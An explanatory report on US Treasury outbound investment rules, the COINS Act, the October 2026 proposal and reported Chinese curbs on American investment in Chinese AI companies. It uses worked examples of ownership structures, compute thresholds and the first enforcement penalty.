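# Chinese and US controls on American investment in Chinese AI companies

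## How American money reaches Chinese AI companies, and who now controls it

Venture funds that invest in dollars have long been an important source of money for Chinese technology start-ups, including those that build AI models. The American government now restricts the investors who supply that money, and the Chinese government restricts the companies that receive it.

The American restrictions apply to the investor. Since 2 January 2025, Treasury Department regulations usually called the outbound investment rule have banned some American investments in Chinese technology firms and required investors to report others. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a stricter replacement. It would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the draft, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict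 US Investments* (2026).

The Chinese restriction applies to the company that would receive the money. Beijing has not published it, so the public knows of it only through press reports, beginning with Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). According to that article, agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, had told several private firms to reject US capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was one of those firms.

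Both sets of controls attach to particular people and particular transactions, so it helps to know first how the money travels.

### Rounds, funds, sales and listings

A company that trains AI models spends heavily for years before it earns much. It usually covers the gap by selling new shares to investors in a series of venture rounds. In each round the two sides agree what the company is worth before the new money arrives, and that figure fixes how much of it the investors get:

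investors' share = new money ÷ (value before the round + new money)

MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, raised $390.4 million in August 2025. The company was valued at $3.85 billion before the investment, so the new investors got about 9.2 per cent of it. This was MiniMax's seventh round since late 2021, and the seven rounds raised roughly $1.56 billion in total.

Investors in such rounds get rights as well as shares. MiniMax's early backers, for example, had rights to information, to appoint directors and to buy into later rounds. Investors also help the companies, and American officials worry about that help at least as much as about the money. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the October proposal, refers to "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investments and help companies succeed.

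A venture fund is normally a partnership between general partners, who manage it, and limited partners, who supply most of the capital. The general partners choose the companies, sign the deals and often sit on the boards. The limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, have little or no say over where the money goes. One of MiniMax's backers, IDG China Venture Capital Fund VI, is a partnership of this kind registered in the Cayman Islands. The investors in it and a sister partnership are mainly overseas companies, pension funds and funds that invest in other funds.

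Apart from a venture round, shares in a start-up commonly change hands in three ways. One is a secondary sale, in which a current shareholder sells existing shares to someone else. The company's owners change, but all the money goes to the seller. It is therefore unclear whether an instruction that reportedly concerns funding rounds also covers secondary sales.

In an acquisition, one buyer takes all of a company, or enough of it to gain control. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to acquire Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Bloomberg Law describes the April instruction as part of Beijing's response to that deal.

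An initial public offering lists a company's shares on a stock exchange, where the company can raise money from the public and early investors can eventually sell. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026 and raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to Maples Group (2026), the company's Cayman Islands legal counsel.

### From a pension fund to a Beijing start-up

Suppose a pension fund in Ohio puts money into a venture fund in California, and the venture fund backs an AI start-up in Beijing. (The case is invented, but the structure is standard.) The ownership chain might look like this:

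1. The pension fund, as a limited partner, holds 10 per cent of the venture fund.
2. The venture fund, on its general partners' decision, buys 5 per cent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands.
3. The Cayman company owns all of a Hong Kong company.
4. The Hong Kong company owns all of a subsidiary in mainland China.
5. The subsidiary has contracts with the Beijing start-up, which employs the engineers and runs the product. It owns no shares in the start-up.

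Ignoring fees, the pension fund has a claim on 0.5 per cent (10 per cent of 5 per cent) of the Cayman company's value, but it legally owns none of the start-up in Beijing. If the Cayman company is worth $4 billion, the pension fund's claim is worth $20 million.

Foreign investors buy shares in the offshore holding company, which is the Cayman company in the middle of the structure. According to *Understanding China's Variable Interest Entities*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, each founder gets permission from China's foreign exchange regulator to set up a company in the British Virgin Islands. These personal companies become the Cayman company's first shareholders. Without this extra layer, the founders would have to change their registrations in China each time a new investor came in.

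The last link relies on contracts instead of ownership. Accountants call a business controlled this way a variable interest entity, or VIE. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, warns small investors about Chinese VIEs in its bulletin *U.S.-Listed Companies Operating Chinese Businesses Through a VIE Structure*. The contracts typically include powers of attorney that let the subsidiary vote the Chinese owners' shares, a pledge of those shares as security, and an exclusive services agreement that lets the subsidiary collect the profits as fees. If the contracts give the offshore parent enough control, American accounting rules let it report the start-up's revenue and costs as its own.

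Founders use these contracts because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries. The limit on telecommunications is the one that usually affects AI companies, since a firm offering a chatbot or an app to the Chinese public may need an internet licence, and foreigners generally cannot own more than half of the business that holds it. The SEC's *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers* describes the contracts as "intended to mimic direct ownership" where the law prohibits it.

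By the SEC's account, variable interest entities (VIEs) are a weak substitute for ownership. The Chinese government has never expressly accepted them as a lawful way around its limits on foreign investment, and it could decide at any time that the contracts break Chinese law. When it banned for-profit tutoring in July 2021, the accompanying guidelines prohibited foreign investment in education companies through VIEs. The SEC's *Sample Letter to China-Based Companies* (2021) asks issuers to state on the prospectus cover that they are a Cayman holding company, not a Chinese operating company, and to disclose, if true, that no court has tested the contracts. So well before April 2026, many American investors' stakes in China depended partly on Beijing's continued tolerance of these structures.

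An offshore parent may own its mainland business or control it by contract. MiniMax controlled one Shanghai business by contract until June 2025. It then moved the assets that required an internet licence into companies mostly owned by one of its founders, and took full ownership of the rest. Chinese financiers call both arrangements a "red-chip structure".

Li (2026), in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings*, reported in June that tighter Chinese scrutiny of foreign capital was making more companies dismantle that structure. Moonshot AI is the best-known example. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, wrote that the company went through an overhaul to unwind its overseas holding company. A mid-November 2026 account from the *Wall Street Journal*, relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？*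 (2026), describes the work as still under way. Moonshot planned to wind down its Cayman company, buy back the early investors' shares in it, and have those investors put the money into its main operating company on the mainland.

In the Ohio example, that would remove links three to five and leave the venture fund holding shares in the start-up itself. Foreign money would not necessarily disappear. 钛媒体 adds that investors might still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland, and interprets the plan as a change in how capital enters the company.

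### Inbound and outbound screening

Governments can stop a cross-border investment at either end. Under inbound screening, the host state, where the target company is based, reviews foreign buyers and can refuse them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. China has its own foreign investment security review, under measures in force since 2021.

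Under outbound screening, the home state restricts what its own investors may do abroad. A host state fears that a foreign owner will gain control of a sensitive business or learn its secrets, while a home state fears that its citizens' money and advice will strengthen a rival. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the home state's concern in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026): "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can."

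In the Ohio example, the American rule applies to the pension fund and especially to the general partners in California, while the Chinese instruction applies to the start-up in Beijing. Either government can stop the deal on its own.

China has the stronger position, because it can refuse investment from any country, while the United States can restrict only its own investors. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has invested in MiniMax, and a US ban on American investors does not by itself keep such a fund out. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes a similar worry at the Treasury that European companies could keep using Chinese biotechnology innovations while American drug companies could not. Rhodium, a research firm that follows China, expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching controls.

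China's April instruction is an inbound control, because it concerns American money coming in, and it is unusual in singling out capital from one country. The word "outbound" can mislead here, because China also has separate controls on what leaves the country. Rhodium Group writes of Beijing building up "its own outbound restrictions in parallel". Under rules in effect since 1 June 2026, the authorities can review Chinese investments overseas and limit transfers of technology and the sending of experts abroad, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

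### The sequence of measures

- 9 August 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which named China, with Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and picked out three technologies: semiconductors, quantum information technology and AI. The law firm HSF Kramer traces its legal basis to a 1977 statute on economic emergencies.
- 2 January 2025: The Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect. Over roughly the next 21 months, the U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments, from senders as varied as venture firms, investment banks and individual entrepreneurs.
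- 18 December 2025: The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) became law and gave the programme a basis in statute. It changed nothing at once. The existing rule stays in force until new regulations replace it, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue them, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. Congress placed the Act's investment provisions in the Defense Production Act, the statute that also houses CFIUS, and HSF Kramer notes that they expire after seven years.
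- April 2026: News broke of the Chinese instruction to refuse American capital without approval. In the same month China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.
- 22 October 2026: The Treasury published its proposed replacement for the outbound investment rule, with public comments due by 7 December.

Listed in order, the Chinese measures look like a response in kind, with Beijing telling Chinese companies not to sell after Washington told American investors not to buy. Do the two sets of controls have the same targets, exceptions and penalties? How do they together affect a deal that has to satisfy both governments, and the total supply of American money for Chinese AI?

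## How the US rule in force sorts an investment

Under the outbound investment rule, an American who wants to invest in a Chinese AI company has to work out whether the rule prohibits the deal, allows it if the investor reports it, or does not apply. No official checks the answer beforehand. The U.S. Treasury ruled out case-by-case review in its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), which it has updated several times since.

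The U.S. Treasury (2024) issued the rule as Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It amounts to five tests, and a deal has to meet all of them before the rule applies:

1. The investor is a US person, or a foreign entity that a US person controls.
2. The company receiving the investment has a close enough tie to China, Hong Kong or Macau.
3. The deal is of a type that the rule lists, such as a purchase of shares.
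4. The company works on a listed technology. The details of that work decide whether the deal is prohibited or notifiable.
5. The investor knows these facts, or would have known them after a proper inquiry.

A company with both the Chinese tie and the listed work is a "covered foreign person". The rule still exempts some deals that meet all five tests.

### The investor and the target

A US person is any American citizen or permanent resident, any entity organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States, even as a visitor. For example, a Chinese citizen who works for a Singapore fund is a US person while visiting San Francisco for a week, although the fund is not.

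A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent is responsible for its investments under the rule. A parent is anyone who holds more than half of the votes in an entity or on its board. A fund's general partner or investment adviser also counts as its parent, however little of the fund it owns. A Cayman Islands fund with a general partner in California is therefore a "controlled foreign entity" of that partner.

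The American parent must report any notifiable deal that such an entity makes, and must take "all reasonable steps" to stop it from making a prohibited one. These steps include compliance agreements, staff training, audits and the use of the parent's voting rights. One commenter on the draft wanted the word "all" removed as unachievable. In the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the rule and replies to comments, officials explain that they kept the word because they feared parents might otherwise think that taking only some reasonable steps was enough.

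The target can count as tied to China if it is incorporated there, headquartered there or has its main place of business there. A company anywhere in the world also counts if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or its board's votes. The U.S. Treasury gives the example of a company based outside China whose ten-member board includes six Chinese citizens. A start-up in California can also count if its majority owner is a Chinese citizen without American permanent residence.

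An offshore holding company can also meet this test. If managers in Beijing run the Cayman company, its main place of business is in China. If they do not, it can still be covered because of its finances. A company counts as a covered foreign person when it has a stake in a Chinese developer, or a contractual power to direct one, and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to that developer. The wording on contractual power closely fits a variable interest entity. An investor must also add together the percentages for several developers, so a company that gets 30 per cent of its net income from one and 21 per cent from another is covered, with a total of 51 per cent. The percentages must be for the same measure, so 30 per cent of capital spending and 21 per cent of net income would fall short.

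The US Treasury does not publish a list of covered foreign persons. Commenters asked for one because banks can automatically screen names against a list. The Treasury replied that any list would change constantly, omit some companies, and encourage companies to reorganise to stay off it.

### The deal

The rule covers most venture deals because they involve buying shares or something that can turn into shares, such as a convertible note. It also covers loans that carry a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors, new operations in China, joint ventures, and some stakes in foreign investment funds. There is no minimum size for a share purchase. The rule applies regardless of who sells the shares, so it covers secondary sales as well as venture rounds.

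An investor makes one covered transaction by acquiring a convertible note and may make another when the note converts, so the acquisition and the conversion each need their own check.

Licensing, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside the rule unless the parties use them to evade it. An American investment bank can underwrite a Chinese company's share offering as long as it acquires no shares itself. A bank that only transfers the money for someone else's investment does not count as investing.

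Investors cannot avoid the rule by investing through an intermediary. If an American buys into a vehicle set up to invest in a Chinese AI developer, the purchase is an indirect covered transaction, however many layers lie between. If the American instead buys into an ordinary business whose Chinese subsidiaries are too small to make it a covered foreign person, the U.S. Treasury looks at what the money is for. The deal is covered if the prospectus mentions funding those subsidiaries, but generally not if the investor has no reason to think the money is meant for them.

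The duties fall on the venture fund in California, not on the invented pension fund in Ohio. The pension fund is a US person, but a limited partner in an American venture fund does not count as buying an indirect stake in the companies that the fund later backs. A stake in a foreign fund would be a covered transaction if the pension fund knew that the foreign fund was likely to invest in Chinese AI, semiconductor or quantum companies, and the foreign fund then made an investment that the rule would cover if an American made it.

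### The AI criteria

The rule's definition of an AI system covers nearly any software that uses data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and any application that runs on such software. The rule sorts deals into tiers by what the system is for and how much computation its training took. Either criterion alone can place a deal in a tier, and if a deal qualifies for more than one tier, the strictest applies.

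| Treatment of the deal | Purpose of the AI system | Computation used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Designed exclusively for, or intended by the company for, a military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance end use | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are primarily biological sequences |
| Notifiable, if not prohibited | Designed for any of those end uses; or intended by the company for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | More than 10²³ operations |
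| Free of both duties | None of the above | 10²³ operations or fewer |

Military end uses range from weapons targeting to the logistics of combat systems. The word "government" in "government intelligence or mass-surveillance" applies only to intelligence, so mass surveillance by a private company counts too. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's consent to find its weak points.

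The tiers are hard to tell apart when the distinction depends on a system's purpose. Investment is prohibited if the system is designed only for armies. If it is designed for both armies and civilians, the deal is notifiable, unless the company intends military use, in which case it is prohibited. Among these dual-use systems, the notifiable group is therefore narrow, covering those whose developers had military use in mind at the design stage but do not now intend it. Commenters complained that investors could hardly tell such cases apart. The U.S. Treasury conceded that design intent may be hard to establish, especially in young companies, and suggested looking at the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results, and at how far it had customised the model.

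The company must also "develop" the system. Making a substantive modification to someone else's system, such as removing the safeguards from another company's model, counts as development, but routine maintenance does not. A company that fine-tunes an outside model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use is generally exempt, unless the use is military, intelligence or surveillance, or involves forensics, penetration testing or robots.

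An otherwise notifiable investment is prohibited if the company does any work the rule covers and appears on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

### A worked calculation

AI developers measure training computation in floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The rule counts the total number of operations performed during training, not operations per second, which measure a computer's speed.

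For language models there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

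Take an invented Beijing company whose largest model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹³) = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is 42 times the notification threshold and a little under half of the prohibition threshold. Unless the model's purpose triggers stricter treatment, an American venture fund may invest in the company but must report the deal. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach the prohibition threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens. If a company's only model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, its training would total 5.4 × 10²² operations, and the compute test would neither prohibit an investment in the company nor require a report.

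This is only an estimate. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those, which can be far fewer than the total number. Later stages of training also add more computation. An investor in a company near a threshold would want the developer's own records.

The U.S. Treasury also requires investors to add up the compute of each model when a developer combines several trained models into one system. The same applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to reproduce what an existing one has learned. If the 3-billion-parameter model had learned from the 70-billion-parameter one, its total would be about 4.25 × 10²⁴ operations, almost all of it from the larger model, and an investment in its developer would be notifiable. If the larger model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, the investment would be prohibited. This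 stops a company from escaping the rule by shrinking a big model, but the investor may need figures that belong to a different developer.

### Why the thresholds date

The Treasury based the thresholds on the models that existed at the time. For notification, it had proposed three candidates, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and it chose the lowest after considering how many publicly known Chinese models each would cover. It explained that 10²³ would include models at the lower end of the large-scale systems released so far. For the prohibition, several commenters wanted 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. The Treasury chose 10²⁵ anyway because it covered a number of Chinese models large enough to matter for national security.

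Three commenters warned that thresholds chosen this way would need updating, and the Treasury agreed that they would "likely need to evolve". The rule requires the Treasury Secretary to reassess them periodically, though officials did not expect to apply a new threshold to investments already made. The 2024 figures are still in force two years later.

A fixed computation threshold can come to cover too many ordinary models and miss capable ones. As developers use more computation for training, a threshold that once covered only unusually large models begins to cover ordinary ones, and investors file reports on deals of little interest. Meanwhile, better methods make the models below the threshold more capable without using more computation. Raising the threshold would reduce the unneeded reports but exclude more of the capable models.

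The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. One commenter called it easier to administer than the alternatives, despite its limits, and the Treasury noted that with a threshold an investor may not have to judge what a developer intended. This is an advantage over the purpose tests, at least where the developer will disclose its compute figures. The October 2026 proposal would nevertheless drop the thresholds.

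### The duty to inquire

Under the rule, an investor "knows" a fact if the investor is actually aware of it, is aware that it is highly probable, or has reason to know it. The "reason to know" standard creates a duty to inquire. An investor who doesn't make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be treated as knowing whatever the inquiry would have revealed.

In practice, the investor questions the company, searches public and commercial databases, and asks for written guarantees about its owners and its work. Evasive answers and refusals to give guarantees count as warning signs. A guarantee helps show that the investor had no reason for suspicion, but the U.S. Treasury does not treat it as a safe harbour. Commenters objected that Chinese restrictions on information, or privacy concerns, might prevent a company from answering. The Treasury still expected investors to be able to establish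 whether a target had the Chinese tie.

An investor who inquires properly but misses something has not broken the rule. If that investor later gains actual knowledge that the deal was covered, however, they must report it within 30 days, even if the rule would have prohibited it.

The tests apply on the day of the deal, and the investor has no duty to monitor the company afterwards. AI start-ups tend to train larger models with each round of funding, but an investor who bought shares when a company's largest model had been trained with 10²² operations does not have to sell them when the next one uses 10²⁵. Joining the company's next round would be a new transaction and need a new check. The investor also has to consider plans already known at the time of the deal, because awareness that an event is highly probable counts as knowledge. Investing in a round raised openly to pay for a training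 run above 10²⁵ operations would therefore be risky, even if the company had not yet started the run.

### Exceptions

The widest exception is for publicly traded securities. Americans may buy shares that trade on a stock exchange anywhere, or over the counter, without reporting the purchase. A fund that could not join a Chinese AI company's private round can buy the company's shares once they are listed in Hong Kong, even if its models were trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, unless another American law prohibits it. The rule focuses on deals likely to bring a company advice and contacts as well as money, and stock market buyers usually don't provide advice or contacts.

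For the same reason, the exception does not apply if the investor gets more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Those protections include the right to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, but not the right to appoint a director.

The Treasury at first held that the right to nominate a director, who must then win a shareholder vote, also went beyond the standard protections. But mainland Chinese company law generally gives this right to anyone with 1 per cent of the shares, and Hong Kong law to anyone with 2.5 per cent, so for a year a large holding could lose the exception automatically. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the Treasury reversed its position on nomination rights that all similar shareholders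 have.

Under the same guidance, an American may sign up for shares in an initial public offering before the company lists, provided that the shares are publicly traded when the investor acquires them. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte infers that Americans can act as cornerstone investors, who commit to buying part of an offering in advance.

A limited partner's stake in a fund is also exempt if the partner commits no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that the fund will not use the partner's money for covered deals. Only the promise is of much use to a large pension fund. In 2025 NCTR, which represents American teachers' retirement systems, reported that there was still no standard wording for it.

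The remaining exceptions are narrower:

- Registered funds and derivatives: Americans may invest in index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that are registered with the SEC. They may also hold derivatives that carry no right to acquire shares.
- Older commitments: a fund may call on money that an investor bound itself to provide before 2 January 2025. A contract to buy into a particular company, signed before that date and completed after it, does not qualify.
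- Complete buyouts: an American may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company, if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.
- Existing subsidiaries: an American parent may fund a foreign subsidiary's unlisted activities, and may maintain listed ones that the subsidiary already had before the rule took effect.
- Staff shares: employees may accept shares or options as pay.
- Defaulted loans: a bank in a lending syndicate may receive voting rights when a borrower defaults, if the bank does not lead the syndicate and cannot act against the borrower alone.
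- Partner countries: the Treasury Secretary may exempt certain deals involving countries that address the same risks themselves.

### Americans who work for foreign investors

Under this rule, a foreign fund with no American parent can invest in any Chinese AI company, but US persons on its staff may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited if an American made it.

An American on the investment committee of a Gulf sovereign wealth fund would break the rule by voting to invest in a Chinese developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. To comply, the American has to stay out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations. The fund can then go ahead with the deal.

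The ban applies to people with authority over the decision. An American accountant who examines the target's books on management's instructions does not direct the deal, and neither does a lawyer who only gives advice. The ban does not cover notifiable deals, so the committee member could vote for one without having to report it.

### Reports and exemptions

An investor in a notifiable deal has until 30 days after completion to file a report with the US Treasury, so the Treasury may learn of the deal only after the money has moved. The report sets out the price, the commercial reasons for the deal, the resulting shareholding and board seats, and the known users of the company's technology. The investor must keep a copy and the supporting papers for ten years. The rule has no approval step, and the Treasury tells investors to expect only an acknowledgement of receipt.

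One commenter proposed a licensing system that would let the parties show that an AI system would not reach military, intelligence or surveillance users. The U.S. Treasury rejected the idea because reviewing each transaction would take too much time and staff, and because AI systems that meet the prohibition criteria would be unlikely to get approval.

If a deal is prohibited and no exception applies, it can go ahead only with a national interest exemption. The investor has to explain why the deal would serve the United States, for example by protecting a critical supply chain or the country's technological lead. The Treasury Secretary decides after consulting other departments and may attach conditions. The Treasury expects to grant exemptions "only in exceptional circumstances".

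### The first penalty

The Treasury was already pursuing possible violations of the rule by 13 May 2025, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). The venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus drew one inquiry. The Treasury issued its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

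On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, a private company that develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi LLC, an American company that is also the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center. Amidi was required to report the investment within 30 days but did not. The Treasury found the deal through its routine market monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

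Amidi's subsidiary was allowed to buy the shares, and the violation was the failure to report the purchase. The deal was most likely notifiable under the criterion for AI that controls robots, which applies regardless of how much computation a company uses. When the Treasury wrote the rule, it considered excluding medical and automotive robots but decided that it wanted to be notified of those deals too.

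The maximum civil penalty is the greater of two amounts: twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum that rises with inflation. The fixed sum was $377,700 until 14 January 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). For Amidi the figures compare as follows:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the investment | $92,478 |
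| Twice its value | $184,956 |
| Fine | $200,000 |
| Fixed maximum at the time of the violation | $377,700 |

The fine was about 2.2 times what the fund had invested and about 53 per cent of the maximum. The fixed sum allowed a fine above twice the deal's value. At the 2025 figure, the fixed sum sets the limit for every deal worth less than $188,850. Above that, the limit is twice the deal's value, so an investor who failed to report a $50 million stake could face a penalty of up to $100 million.

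The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the factors officials weigh in setting a fine, including the harm to national security, the investor's intent and the quality of its compliance work. Prompt self-disclosure counts in the investor's favour, but generally not if someone else has already reported the conduct. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell if the deal was prohibited, but not if it was only notifiable. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

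## What the COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal would change

The rule that applied to Amidi was based on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The COINS Act of December 2025 made revocation much harder, because it requires the Treasury to issue new regulations for the programme. The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026. Under the draft, an American venture fund could no longer invest in a private Chinese company that develops AI, however small the company's models.

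The draft has no legal force yet, and investors still follow the current rule.

### What Congress settled

Some members of Congress had been trying to deal with the effects of American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The law firm Steptoe says the COINS Act is largely meant to stop the programme from depending entirely on the executive branch. But Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the Act keeps the president's power to exempt activities in the national interest.

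The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, along with Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. After the US government captured Maduro, the law firm Sidley (2026) could not tell whether Venezuela would still count. The Treasury has since said in a fact sheet that Venezuela does not currently meet the draft's definition, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026). Congress also added two sectors, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, to the existing three.

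For investors in Chinese AI, the new definition of a covered foreign person matters more than the extra countries. Orrick lists its four branches, any one of which is enough:

- a company that is organised in a country of concern or has its principal place of business there;
- a member of the country's political leadership, including the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party;
- a company in which that country, its government, or the companies and people above together own at least half;
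- a company under the "direction or control" of any of them.

Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, compares this definition with the current one, which includes ordinary Chinese citizens and companies for which covered businesses account for more than half of revenue, profit or spending. The Act's four branches include neither group. Congress therefore narrowed the definition in some ways and widened it in others, and the Treasury's draft partly reverses the narrowing.

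Of the Act's changes, the law firm Covington (2025) expects the "direction or control" branch and a procedure for advisory opinions to matter most in practice. Through the procedure, investors could ask the Treasury how it interprets the regulations. Skadden expects it to be narrow, but it would still be more than investors have now. The Act also provides for a public database of covered companies that work on the listed technologies. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls the database a potentially powerful resource for investors, if the Treasury publishes it. In 2024 the Treasury refused requests for such a list.

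Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but Skadden said in January 2026 that the Treasury had requested less than $10 million for it, with authority to hire seven new civilian staff.

### What Congress left to the Treasury

The Act names the sectors but leaves the Treasury Secretary to set the technical parameters that determine whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither. The Secretary may also add technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments. The Treasury's press release, carried by Newsroom America as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes these powers.

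The ban on investing in every AI developer is mostly the Treasury's choice, because Congress required regulations that cover AI but let the Secretary decide how much AI investment to prohibit. The Treasury could keep a reporting tier for small models in the final rule without new legislation.

The Treasury added biotechnology, which Congress had left off its list of sectors. The draft would ban investment in companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines or biofuels, and in developers of brain-computer interfaces, including interfaces that need no surgery. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring reports on deals in this sector, to learn about the risks, and to ban investment in at most a few niches with clear military uses. The draft would also widen the semiconductor rules by banning more kinds of investment and requiring reports on deals with developers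 or producers of any remaining type of chip.

### A ban covering every AI developer

The draft prohibits investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or "SI system". Here the term just means AI, although AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that would far outperform people at almost everything. Stan reports that President Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the Treasury adopted the new name. According to Rhodium Group, the definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as software agents, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

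The changes would remove the compute thresholds and the option of investing and filing a report. The table shows how this would affect private investments in four Chinese developers whose products have no military, intelligence or surveillance use. The first two are the invented companies from the earlier calculations.

| What the company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-billion-parameter model (5.4 × 10²² operations) | No duty | Prohibited |
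| A 70-billion-parameter model (4.2 × 10²⁴ operations) | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI that controls robots, with little computation | Notifiable | Prohibited |

The changes would affect the smallest developer most, because investment in it would go from unrestricted to illegal. The last row describes a company like Noematrix, the robotics company in the Amidi case. Amidi broke the current rule only by not reporting the purchase. Under the draft, the purchase itself would probably be a violation, and the Treasury could force a sale.

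Rhodium Group reads the change as an admission that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The old thresholds had that weakness, but the Treasury could have addressed it without a blanket ban by updating the figures, as it said in 2024 it expected to do, or by making every AI deal notifiable.

Under a total ban, investors would no longer have to obtain a developer's training records or guess what it intended a product for. But they would need to know whether a company develops AI at all, which can be hard to determine for an ordinary business. For example, a clothing retailer in Shenzhen might train a small model to recommend shirts. The current rule is unlikely to affect an investment in the retailer, because the model is far below the thresholds and has no sensitive purpose. If the final rule counts such a model as an SI system and the retailer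 as its developer, the investment would be prohibited.

The Treasury would also lose information under a ban. It has received about 100 notifications so far, roughly five a month. Lawful private investments in AI developers would mostly stop, and so would the notifications about them. Officials would have to rely more on their own monitoring, which they already use to look for deals that investors failed to report.

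### Which companies count as Chinese

The current rule mostly relies on locations and ownership percentages to decide whether a company is tied to China. The draft adds a test with no percentage threshold. According to Rhodium Group, it would cover a company subject to the "control or direction" of a Chinese person. That person could be an individual, a company or part of the government, and would need the power to run the business "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise".

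American securities law defines control in much the same words. The phrase "by contract" fits variable interest entities, and "or otherwise" could cover undocumented arrangements. The draft also includes control by an ordinary citizen, while the Act's four branches mention only control by a state, its leaders or its companies.

The draft would also redefine "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries on its main activities, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid repeating its difficulties with Manus, which had moved to Singapore by the time officials questioned an American investment in it.

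A hypothetical company shows how the two changes work. It is incorporated and headquartered in Singapore, and most of its directors are Singaporean. American and Singaporean funds own 70 per cent of it, and its Chinese founder owns the other 30 per cent. It has no Chinese subsidiary, but its contract with the founder gives him the power to run the company.

This company would probably not be a covered foreign person under the current rule, because Chinese persons hold less than half of its shares and board votes. The draft would probably cover it, because the founder can direct the company's management by contract. The company could still be covered after a Singaporean replaced the founder, if most of its engineers worked in Beijing.

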